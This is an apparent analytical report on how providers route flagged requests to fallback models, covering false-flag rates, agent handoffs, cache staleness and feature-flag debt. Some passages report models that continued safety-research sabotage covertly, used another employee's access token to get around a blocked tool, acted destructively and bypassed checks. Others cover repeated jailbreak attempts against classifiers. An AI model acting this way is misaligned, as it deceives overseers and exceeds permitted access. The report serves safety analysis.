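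A third rule applies in Anthropic's client library, the code that many developers use to call the API. Its fallback helper keeps a conversation on the model that accepted the request for as long as the program reuses the same state object, and Anthropic mentions no time limit. The same conversation might therefore return to Fable 5 after an hour in one program but never return to it in another.

### What a false flag costs

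Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless turns, independently of one another. A session of 100 harmless turns then has a 0.998^100, or about 82 percent, chance of no flag, so about 18 percent of such sessions are flagged at least once. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions isn't directly comparable, because it covers sessions of all lengths and includes correct flags.

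With per-message switching, the weaker model answers 0.2 percent of turns. With session-long switching, it answers turn t if a flag has occurred at any point up to t, which has probability

1 − 0.998^t

When a downgrade lasts for the rest of the session, classifier mistakes downgrade about 9.5 percent of turns, averaged over a 100-turn session. That is 47 times as many turns as when a downgrade lasts one turn, even though the classifier makes the same mistakes. An affected session has 52 of its 100 turns downgraded on average.

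Session-long switching sends a larger share of turns to the weaker model as sessions get longer. Over 500 turns, 63 percent of sessions are flagged at least once, and 37 percent of all turns go to the weaker model. With per-message switching, the share is still 0.2 percent.

Real flags are unlikely to be independent. Vaughan, an outsider, inferred from users' bug reports that the Codex classifier responded to the build-up of security vocabulary over a session, and so treated harmless later commands as risky. The words included "token", "payload" and "HTTP 403", which are routine in web development. Anthropic's checks also cover the whole conversation, so one flagged passage could well cause several flags there too.

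Flags also cluster by occupation, as they did among the biologists who used Fable 5. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists ordinary defensive tasks that set off the Codex classifier, such as reviewing how a system stores its secrets or assessing a known flaw in a software library. A security engineer may do these tasks every day.

The overall flag rate in the table stays at 0.2 percent of turns, and only the distribution of the flags changes. In the "ten turns" column, a switch lasts for the flagged turn and the next nine, and each new flag restarts the count.

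| How false flags fall | Sessions flagged | Weaker turns: one message | Weaker turns: ten turns | Weaker turns: whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on everyone | 18% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| In runs of ten turns | 2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| On one user in twenty, at 4% of their turns | 4.9% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| The same case, affected users only | 98% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

A sticky switch adds less harm when flags come in runs, because the classifier would have flagged many of the following turns anyway. If the flags are concentrated on particular people, one user in twenty gets the weaker model three-quarters of the time, even though the average across all users is 3.8 percent.

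Correlated false flags also make strike counts less reliable. Suppose an account sends 1,000 turns and is restricted after eight flags (OpenAI's system card does not give the real threshold). If false flags are independent, about 0.1 percent of innocent accounts reach eight. If the same number of flags come in runs of ten, a single run is enough to trigger the restriction, and about 18 percent of innocent accounts are restricted. A strike system should therefore count separate incidents, perhaps one per session, instead of individual flags.

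### Flagged text stays in the conversation

The simplest reason to make a switch last is that the flagged text is still in the conversation. If it triggers the classifier again on the next turn, the user waits through a failed attempt and gets the weaker model anyway.

That prediction will sometimes be wrong, and a sticky switch prevents the provider from finding out. In principle, the provider could keep running the classifier while the weaker model answers, and switch back after a few clean turns. For Fable 5.1, this would undo part of the saving, because the model would have to process the conversation to produce the activations that its first-stage probe checks.

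Resetting the context removes the cause. In its API guidance, Anthropic recommends that developers do this automatically when they detect a refusal, which loses the conversation's history. It also recommends that developers who write their own retries stay on the fallback model instead of switching back, which means going without the stronger model. A reset is often fine for a customer-service chatbot, but an agent eighty turns into a repair may need the history more than the better model, although changing models also has drawbacks.

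Editing the flagged message, which the Claude apps allow, is a smaller reset that keeps most of the history. It works less well if the trigger was in a web page or file, since the user may not know which passage to remove. Identifying the source of the flag in a notice would help honest users, but it would also show attackers what to disguise.

### Repeat attempts cost money

Anthropic's stated reason for sticky routing is that it avoids paying on every turn for an attempt the classifier would predictably decline. In June this was a weak argument from the customer's point of view, because a refusal that arrived before any output was free. Sticky routing mainly saved customers time, and it saved Anthropic computing power.

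Anthropic now charges for such refusals when they involve biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them. Cyber refusals that come before any output are still free, so a wrongly flagged security engineer again saves mostly time.

The cost of switching is a better argument for sticky downgrades. Providers cache the processed conversation so that a model doesn't have to process all of it again at each turn. Each model has its own cache, so after a switch the new model has to write one from scratch, which costs more than reading an existing one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how the company refunds this extra cost when a request moves to a fallback model. A developer who handles the retry by hand has five minutes to claim the credit. Anthropic describes no similar credit for moving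 back up, so a developer could pay the extra cost repeatedly if a conversation alternates between two models.

At one false flag in 500 turns, avoiding an occasional extra cache write hardly justifies running 9.5 percent of turns on a weaker model. A short sticky period makes more sense if flags come in quick succession. A ten-turn limit avoids most of the switching back and forth and, if flags are independent, reduces the share of turns on the weaker model from 9.5 to 1.9 percent.

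It also matters whether the limit is measured in time or in turns. Someone who writes every five minutes sends about 12 messages in an hour. An agent that calls the model every 20 seconds makes 180 calls in that time, so a one-hour limit would outlast the 100-turn session. A limit that new flags extend, like OpenAI's in June, may never expire for people whose normal work sets off the classifier.

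### Probing gets harder

Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of harmful requests, and an attacker tries five rewordings of the same one. If each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. If the first catch moves the attacker to a weaker model permanently, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets past, so the chance falls to 20 percent.

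There is good evidence that repeated attempts help attackers. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a single-message jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex with the reasoning monitor switched on. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8 percent of requests in a set of forbidden cyber tasks. If the monitor flagged many of the failed attempts, an account-level limit would have ended most of these runs early.

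A conversation-wide switch provides much less protection against repeated attempts. In the Claude apps, an attacker can change the model picker back, edit the message or open a new conversation. In the API, they can drop the `fallbacks` parameter. Only an account-wide switch makes repeated attempts much harder, and a determined attacker can still open more accounts. Preventing repeated attempts is the most convincing safety argument for sticky downgrades, but it supports account-wide switches, which do the most harm to wrongly flagged users.

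Charging for refusals is a milder deterrent, which Anthropic says it uses to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A refused request costs the normal rate, which probably won't stop someone who needs a single answer but adds up over a million automated attempts. Honest users who are occasionally flagged by mistake pay a little and keep access to the model. The approach depends on false alarms being rare, which is presumably why cyber refusals are exempt.

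A provider can also decide separately how to handle a flagged message and whether to restrict the account. It could switch models for only that message and record the incident, then restrict the account only after several separate incidents and a human review. An honest user would lose one answer per false flag, while a persistent attacker would still eventually be restricted. OpenAI's system card describes most of these measures, though Vaughan's account suggests that Codex rerouted many people for ordinary work.

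### Pausing and other user controls

A provider can ask the user what to do instead of switching models automatically. If Claude users turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try again or send it to a weaker model. OpenAI's optional retry on GPT-5.6 Luna offered a similar choice.

Pausing limits the switch to one request and makes it impossible to overlook. At the assumed rate of 0.2 percent, a user would face one pause in 500 turns. The security engineer would face one on about 4 percent of turns, which is irritating but arguably better than spending three-quarters of the session on a weaker model. Pausing works badly for unattended tasks, since an agent that pauses at midnight may do nothing until morning. It also doesn't stop probing, because an attacker can edit the request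 and retry.

People who are often flagged can apply for verification through Anthropic and OpenAI programmes that relax the safeguards for approved security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does not yet include Opus 5.5, so a verified team has to choose between the newer model with standard cyber safeguards and Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. OpenAI tells approved Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT to turn on a setting called Daybreak before they send a request, because standard refusals apply while it is off.

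These routes can be slow for a user already under restriction. OpenAI said in June that reporting a mistaken check would not immediately remove account-level checks. Vaughan mentions waits of several weeks for Trusted Access and one user's report that false flags had blocked the verification process.

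## Consistency within an agent session

An agent session is a series of model calls, tool uses and results for one task. A coding agent may call its model a hundred times to fix one bug, and each call depends on the files, test results and decisions that came before. The session is consistent if the agent keeps the same plan, permissions, way of using tools and standards of caution throughout.

A handoff occurs when one variant takes over work that another began. In a chat, it may mean one weaker answer, but in an agent session the new variant has to continue half-finished work, sometimes without the reasons behind it. Anthropic notes that a file or web page the agent reads can also trigger a switch, so the user may not have caused it.

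### A coding task through a handoff

Suppose a developer asks an agent on Fable 5 to repair a login service that sometimes rejects valid passwords. The agent runs through the API, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Over 39 calls it reads the code, runs tests and traces the fault to how the service checks session tokens. It also works out, in its private reasoning, that another team uses the same test database, so a reset would destroy that team's data. In call 40 it writes that it will look at expired tokens next, then begins a command that forges one for a test. The cyber classifier fires halfway through the command, and Opus 4.8 takes over.

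Under Anthropic's rules, some of the session crosses to Opus 4.8 and some does not:

| Part of the session | Does Opus 4.8 get it? |
|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions, user's messages | Yes |
| Finished commands and their results, calls 1 to 39 | Yes |
| Fable 5's reasoning, calls 1 to 39 | No |
| Text that Fable 5 wrote in call 40 | With streaming, yes; without, no |
| Fable 5's reasoning in call 40 | No |
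| The unfinished command in call 40 | No |

With streaming, Opus 4.8 continues from the sentence about expired tokens. Without streaming, the API leaves out everything Fable 5 wrote in call 40, and Opus 4.8 answers that call from scratch. On later calls, the developer's program must omit the unfinished command from the history.

The rule is different for web search and other tools that run on Anthropic's servers. The program keeps a search in the history if its result came back. The June edition of the rules also made an exception to fallback. If a classifier fired after one of these tools had run, the API returned a refusal instead of starting the fallback model. A developer who had turned on fallback credit could then continue the partial response without losing the tool's work.

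The lost reasoning is the most serious gap in this example. The history available to Opus 4.8 shows that Fable 5 never reset the test database, but not why. If a test fails because of old data, a reset is an obvious fix to try. If Fable 5 had put the warning against resetting it in a visible message or a notes file, Opus 4.8 would have had it.

Developers can ask for such notes, but a prompt that asks for the model's private notes or a running log of its reasoning can trigger the reasoning-extraction classifier. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of actions. A line such as "shared test database, do not reset" should be fine.

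Leaving out the unfinished command is safe only if nothing has run it. A program that runs each command before the reply ends may already have changed a file when the classifier fires. The change stays on disk, but the history no longer includes the command that made it.

Permissions mostly survive the switch because Opus 4.8 gets the same system prompt and tools. However, restrictions may not carry over if an operator adds them in a system message partway through a session. Opus 4.8 accepts such messages, but a session may also pass through other models, some of which don't. *Preserved thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, says developers should leave the messages out of requests to those models. If an operator had used one to put the production database off limits, a model that didn't receive it would not know about the ban.

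Agents often delegate parts of a task to subagents, which make their own model calls. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls that start inside a tool, so the developer has to set it there as well. Otherwise, the main agent may continue with Opus 4.8 while one subagent stays on Fable 5 and another stops at a refusal.

### Why the reasoning stays behind

Anthropic deliberately withholds the reasoning. The API returns it as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's program sends back with each call so that the model can build on them. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to prevent distillation, according to its support article *Preserved thinking*. For the same reason, it restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

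A safety fallback moves a session down to a model that cannot read the refusing model's reasoning. Anthropic's documentation confirms this for every permitted fallback model. Moving up loses less reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the API keeps other models' reasoning when a conversation moves to Fable 5.2, but drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when the conversation moves to a model such as Opus 5.5.

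The loss can also keep the new model from seeing a warning sign. In one of Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent and found that a tool it needed was blocked for security reasons. It located another employee's access token, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. If Opus 4.8 had taken over at the next call, it would have seen the command but not the reasoning that questioned it.

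If the program has kept the whole history, Fable 5 can read its own earlier reasoning and Opus 4.8's when it resumes. The reasoning from the interrupted call is permanently lost because the program has to remove it. The rest may be out of date, since sticky routing can keep a session on Opus 4.8 for about an hour, and Opus 4.8 may have rewritten files that Fable 5's notes describe.

Dropped reasoning also costs money. Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, presumably because the model has to repeat that reasoning.

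### Cached text from an earlier setting

Adapters and steering vectors avoid this loss, because the same model continues with its reasoning intact. Their problem is in the key-value cache.

At each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then blends their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query. As long as the model's settings stay the same, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so serving software stores them in the key-value cache.

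An adapter can change the numbers that go into the cache. In the notation of *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), the keys are

K = X(W^K + Δ^K)

X holds the activations entering the layer, W^K is the model's own key matrix, and Δ^K is the adapter's correction, which corresponds to αBA in the earlier formula. The layer computes values the same way.

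In the earlier worked example, a layer turned the input (1, 3) into (2, 3) without the adapter and (4, 1) with it at α = 1. Suppose this layer produces keys. A query of (1, 0) then gives the first key a score of 2 and the second a score of 4. If the provider turns the adapter on halfway through a session, a token processed before the switch keeps the key (2, 3) until the software recomputes it, so it gets half the score it should have under the new setting.

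Steering vectors have a similar effect, because the activations they change feed into the keys and values of every later layer.

Old cached entries can matter whether the provider raises or lowers the setting. When a monitor raises α after a series of jailbreak attempts, the model still attends to those attempts through keys and values computed at the weaker setting. If the provider later turns the adapter off, text processed while it was on can still influence what the model writes.

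In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured how old cache entries affect a model's answers. They trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on question answering in small steps, then compared the model's answers with a fresh cache and with a cache up to 32 updates old. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the 32 updates raised the score from 7.1 to 16.4 percent with a fresh cache. With the old cache, the score was 7.0 percent, so the updates gave no benefit even though the new adapter was running.

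Caches up to four updates old made almost no difference to the model's predictions on the same task. On a smaller model, the old cache was good enough in 37 of 72 test conditions, which varied the part of the model updated, the cache's age and the random seed. Cao and colleagues did not test switching a safety adapter on or off, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But moving α from 0 to 1 applies all of an adapter's training at once, which is probably closer to 32 updates than to one.

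Serving software can avoid reusing the wrong cache entries if it labels them well enough. According to Cao and colleagues, current systems check that the text matches and, if they serve several adapters, that the adapter matches too. A session that switches from no adapter to a safety adapter should therefore not reuse entries computed without the adapter. But a retrained adapter with the same name would pass the check, and so might a new α unless the label includes it. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called LOCAL that also records the adapter's version and discards outdated entries.

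The simplest remedy is to process the session again under the new setting. Huang and colleagues found that this took 41 milliseconds for about 2,000 tokens and 919 milliseconds for about 33,000 on a model with 3 billion parameters. Their method cut the longer time to 18 milliseconds, but it works only if the adapter is confined to the model's last layer, and they did not test how useful such an adapter would be. A delay of a second matters little for a safety switch that happens once in a session. A frontier model with a much longer session would need more time, but fallback causes a comparable delay.

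Cao and colleagues save time by recomputing only the layers where the change is likely to matter. In their tests, the model's top choice for the next token matched a full recomputation 94 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the old cache. That may be good enough for question answering, but for a safety control, the provider would want to know what happens in the other 6 percent.

Other designs allow mixed settings. In *LRAgent* (2026), agents with different adapters share one set of keys and a large part of the value cache, because their entries were very similar. Activated LoRA applies an adapter only to tokens after the adapter is activated, so the base model's cache of earlier tokens remains valid. A safety adapter of this kind would suit a monitor that turns it on partway through a session, since the adapter could be trained to work with the base model's cache of earlier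 text.

Fallback normally avoids old cache entries because each model has its own cache. Some researchers want to remove that separation to save time. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes a way to translate one model's cache for another in the same family. The researchers tested it on 100 conversations that alternated between Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the cache went from the larger model to the smaller one, accuracy fell below what the smaller model achieved alone, and the gap grew by 0.33 points per turn. The loss is minor over the ten turns they measured, but it could add up in a session of a hundred calls.

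### The Terminal-Bench comparison

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a rough idea of how much fallback lowers an agent's performance. It has 89 coding tasks that an agent does by typing commands in a terminal. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at every task, or 445 trials. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 84.3 percent and Opus 4.8 82.7 percent. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

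Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the trials without a fallback should have gone about equally well for both. If those trials averaged 88.0 percent, the average x for the trials that fell back follows from

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × x = 84.3

This gives x ≈ 70 percent, about 12 points below the 82.7 percent that Opus 4.8 scored when it worked alone on the whole benchmark. Taking over halfway may not be the cause of this gap.

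The figures don't prove that the handoff itself hurts performance, because the classifier doesn't choose trials at random. It flags tasks that resemble cyber work, which may be harder, especially for Opus 4.8. Across the benchmark, Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by 5.3 points. If that whole deficit came from the 20.9% of trials that were flagged, Opus 4.8 working alone from the start would trail by about 25 points on them (5.3 ÷ 0.209). Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 3.7 points overall, which would be only about 18 points on the same trials. Harder tasks could therefore explain Fable 5's entire loss.

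Chance may also explain some of the difference. Assuming the trials are independent, the 70 percent estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is only a little more than one standard error below 82.7. A better test would compare the handoffs with runs that used Opus 4.8 from the start on the same flagged tasks, but the published scores cover only the benchmark as a whole.

Fable 5 lost much less on ordinary software work. On SWE-bench Pro, which draws its problems from real projects, it scored 80.0 percent with its safeguards on, compared with 80.3 percent for Mythos 5. The classifiers presumably fired less often on these problems.

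### Changing models mid-conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, isolated the handoff more cleanly. They had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. They tried every ordered pair of nine models, with 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. For a first model A and a second model B, the effect of the switch is

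B's score after A's turns − B's score after its own turns

averaged over the same conversations. Because B writes the final answer in both cases, the difference comes from the history and not from B's general ability.

Multi-IF adds instructions about format, length or keywords in each of three turns, and the final answer succeeds only if it meets them all. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant effect. On CoQA, where the model answers ten questions about a passage, 16 did. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

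Switching models mid-conversation lowered some scores and raised others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse on Multi-IF when GPT-5-nano had written the first two turns. GPT-5-nano did 13.1 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it continued the correct format already in the conversation. The effects on CoQA were smaller, up to about 4 points. Although the passage stayed in view, some models apparently accepted earlier answers without checking them against it. A coding agent might likewise accept a previous model's wrong diagnosis.

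The switch most like a safety fallback is from a stronger model to a weaker one by the same company, and the results for it are fairly reassuring. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-mini scored 5.1 points higher after GPT-5.2's turns than after its own. Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change after Sonnet 4.5's turns. Switching back to the stronger model may be riskier. GPT-5.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-mini's turns than after its own, though the evidence was weak. These comparisons are all with the second model working alone, so a weaker model that benefits from the stronger model's earlier turns may still do worse than the stronger model would have.

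Khraishi and colleagues also tried to predict these effects by giving each model one number for its influence on the model that follows and another for its sensitivity to another model's history. For each pair, the sum of the two numbers and a constant explained 70 percent of the variation on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF. However, a model's sensitivity on one benchmark poorly predicted its sensitivity on the other, so a provider would have to measure it on the kind of work its customers do.

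They recommend that providers replay old conversations through a new model before allowing a switch to it, and add a short handoff instruction where results are poor. For the login repair, the instruction might tell Opus 4.8 that another model did the earlier work and that it should ask before deleting or resetting anything.

The study covers only a small part of what happens in an agent session. The conversations were short and used no tools, and the second model wrote a single turn. Over sixty further calls, that model might correct a mistake it inherited or keep building on it.

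### Caution after a handoff

A model that takes over a session can score well and still be less careful than the model it replaced. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which models continued transcripts of an AI research agent that had begun to undermine safety research. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage research in tests without such a transcript.

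Models can therefore act differently when they continue the same history. In a session like this, a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would probably make the agent safer, and a return to Fable 5 would undo the improvement. Mythos 5 was also often covert when it continued the sabotage. In 69 percent of those cases where the transcript included reasoning, its reasoning did not match its visible output. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 0 percent, but it is based on very few cases.

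The transcripts were artificial, and real sessions may never contain anything like them. All the models could also tell the tests from real use when the testers asked. The institute was uncertain what the results mean for deployment. The results are decent evidence that models differ in this respect, but they don't show how often a real handoff would go wrong.

Anthropic ran a similar test with more realistic material, using internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a production database. It cut each session just before that step and let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage, for example to shared databases rather than local code. It also bypassed safety checks and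 exceeded the user's request more often. Such behaviour was rare, at 1 to 2 percent of sessions. But the two models used identical permissions differently, so copying permissions across a handoff doesn't preserve the standard of caution.

In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own transcripts than when they continued another model's. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since each session was included because its original model misbehaved at that point. To reduce the bias, Anthropic averaged the results over transcripts from several models. Separate results for each pair of models would be more useful for planning a fallback, because a provider needs to know what Opus 4.8 does with Fable 5's unfinished work and what Fable 5 does when it gets that work back.

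## Old switches left in place: feature-flag debt

Flag debt is the extra work and risk created by feature flags that remain after they are no longer needed. Engineers have to keep testing code that nobody needs, and a later change can turn it on by accident. Model variants can leave the same kind of debt. One candidate is the text in the claude.ai system prompt that makes up for Fable 5's weakness in conversations about self-harm. Once a later model's training fixes the problem, the text may be unnecessary, but someone has to notice this, test the model without it, and delete the text.

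Some flags should stay in place. A release flag limits a new feature to some users until the feature proves stable, and then the team should remove the flag. An operational flag, such as a kill switch for a component that might fail, can stay as long as the component does. A permission flag, which gives particular users access, can stay too. For an AI provider, a setting that applies a new classifier to one request in a hundred is a release flag. The rule that sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 is an operational flag, and a verified security team's exemption from that rule is a permission flag.

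Temporary flags cause trouble when nobody removes them and they become permanent. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, avoids some of this trouble by keeping an explicit list of flags that never expire, as Tërnava notes in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026).

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. On August 1, 2012, an old flag in SMARS cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later settled with Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure built up over nine years:

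1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted executed shares and told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
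4. In late July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody did.
5. On August 1, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more.

From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order.

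Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still had the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The rollback spread the fault because the previous version contained it, though going back to the previous version is often the safe response to a bad update.

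The old flag was only one of several causes. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. SMARS also had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those coming in. Still, reusing the flag connected a new product to code that had been idle for nine years. With a new flag, Power Peg would presumably have stayed off on the eighth server.

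### How long flags survive

Knight is a single case, but researchers have since measured how common old flags are. Rahman and colleagues studied how Chromium's developers used flags and analysed what practitioners had written about them. According to the summary in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), they found that flags create technical debt (work that a shortcut leaves for later) and need extra maintenance.

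In *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues collected practices from 109 publications and practitioners' documents, then surveyed experts to validate them. They identified 17 practices in four categories: management, initialisation, implementation and clean-up. Practitioners knew they should remove old flags, yet they used the clean-up practices least. Hoyos and colleagues later examined 12 Python projects and surveyed 61 practitioners. They found that developers removed flags for reasons such as a feature having stabilised, but never removed some flags.

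Tërnava tracked flags in two large open-source projects. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, added 603 flags in eight and a half years and removed 448. GitLab, a software development platform, added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038. Half of the flags in Kubernetes lasted at least 734 days, compared with 185 days in GitLab. Much of the difference comes from how often each project releases new versions, since a typical flag lasted about six releases in both.

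The Kubernetes counts include some flags that were only moved within the list. In April 2022, developers sorted the list alphabetically and removed a few old flags, which counted as 112 additions and 123 removals. The raw counts therefore probably understate the share of Kubernetes flags that survive.

At the end of the study, eight active flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab were older than any flag the same project had ever removed. Tërnava calls these active flags de facto permanent.

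*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports a similar backlog at the delivery company DoorDash, where 1,659 of more than 56,000 flags, about 3 percent, were stale. DoorDash estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours, so clearing the backlog would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Its engineers create about 2,300 new flags a month.

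These figures show how many old flags remain. They don't show how often one causes a failure, which may be very rare.

### From flags to 192 configurations

A provider with a modest set of variants can have more combinations than it can test thoroughly. Suppose it has four safety adapters that can each be on or off, a steering vector with three possible strengths, two system prompts and two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). The number of configurations is

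2⁴ × 3 × 2 × 2 = 192

If one of the adapters is obsolete, half of these configurations exist only because nobody removed it. Deleting it leaves 96 configurations, while keeping it and adding a fifth adapter gives 384.

The provider can catch the simpler problems without testing all 192 configurations. A dozen well-chosen ones can include every pair of settings at least once, such as a steering vector for tidy output together with a safety adapter. These tests could still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

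A provider would never deliberately use most of the 192 configurations to serve customers. The danger, as at Knight, is that an unused configuration remains available and a later change selects it. Suppose the provider retires an adapter called "safety-2", leaves the file on some servers and later gives a new adapter the same name. A server that missed the update would load the old adapter, and its logs would show the expected name.

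### Anthropic's fallback targets

Anthropic's rules for flagged requests show how quickly such settings multiply. The table shows which model answers after a fallback, by requested model and type of trigger. It is based on Anthropic's developer documentation and its help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 and for Opus 5 and 5.5.

| Requested model | Cyber | Biology | Frontier AI development | Extraction of reasoning |
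|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | No recommended fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

In June 2026, Fable 5 could switch to only one model, Opus 4.8. The documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, listed Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target, and an Anthropic billing guide told developers to write that model into their requests. Since then, each new model has needed its own entries, and some old entries have changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that this model also sends many flagged cyber and biology queries to less capable models.

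Other companies keep copies of these rules. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as valid fallback models on Amazon's platform. Customers also have copies in their code. A developer who followed the June example may still name Opus 4.8 for every kind of flagged request. A biology student using that developer's product would then get Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5. The software would report no error, because Opus 4.8 is still permitted.

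Developers who let Anthropic choose the fallback model avoid this kind of debt. However, Anthropic doesn't publish each model's default routing through its Models API, so developers can learn which model answered only from the response. A team that has tested its product with one fallback model has a good reason to name that model, but it should also set a date to review that choice.

The help page for Fable lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that fall back to an Opus model, but the developer documentation gives no recommended fallback for them. The apps and the API may behave differently, or one page may be out of date.

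The table also makes Opus 4.8, an older model, hard to retire, because all three rows use it for cyber requests. Opus 5 could not simply replace it, since Opus 5 also relies on it. Anthropic therefore has to keep Opus 4.8 running or redesign the cyber safeguards of several newer models.

Updates may also reach platforms at different times. In August, Anthropic released its retrained biology classifier in its own apps and API first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms to follow. For a while, the same biology question could get different treatment under the same model name, depending on where the customer bought access. Unlike Knight, Anthropic knew about the difference and announced it.

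### Grok's old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by the AI company xAI, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 had changed code upstream of the chatbot and reactivated deprecated instructions, which developers had retired but not deleted. xAI said the instructions were live for 16 hours.

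xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing. The company removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

If this account is right, the incident closely resembles Knight's, with prompt text in place of trading code. But the account is the company's own, and outsiders could check little of it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The line could have been in an unpublished prompt, so its absence doesn't disprove the explanation, but outsiders can't use the published history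 to confirm when xAI used or retired the line.

A competing explanation is that the antisemitic posts came from a new instruction, which xAI had deliberately added shortly before. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) dated the change to Monday, July 7. The Decoder reported that xAI removed this instruction from Grok 3 after the posts, although the newer Grok 4 had a similar one. The removal suggests that xAI also considered the new instruction a risk.

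Some critics objected to a different part of the company's story, the claim by xAI's owner, Elon Musk, that Grok had been too compliant with users. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget noted that some of the offensive replies came without any prompting, which counts against the claim that users manipulated Grok, but not against the claim that old instructions had returned.

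The old instructions and the new one may both have contributed, since they pushed Grok in the same direction. xAI would have had to publish tests with only the old instructions and with only the new one to separate their effects. The incident is a plausible but unproven example of flag debt.

### Where the comparison with software fails

When old code fails, it often crashes, stops compiling or, as at Knight, produces error messages. An old adapter can make a model worse without any of these signs. It fits any checkpoint whose matrices have the same shape, so if a provider replaces the checkpoint and leaves the adapter on, the model still runs and writes fluent answers. The adapter may even keep working well, as it did when Lowet and Kurzeja moved theirs from a base model to the finished chat model. The provider has to measure the model's performance with the adapter on to know whether it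 still works.

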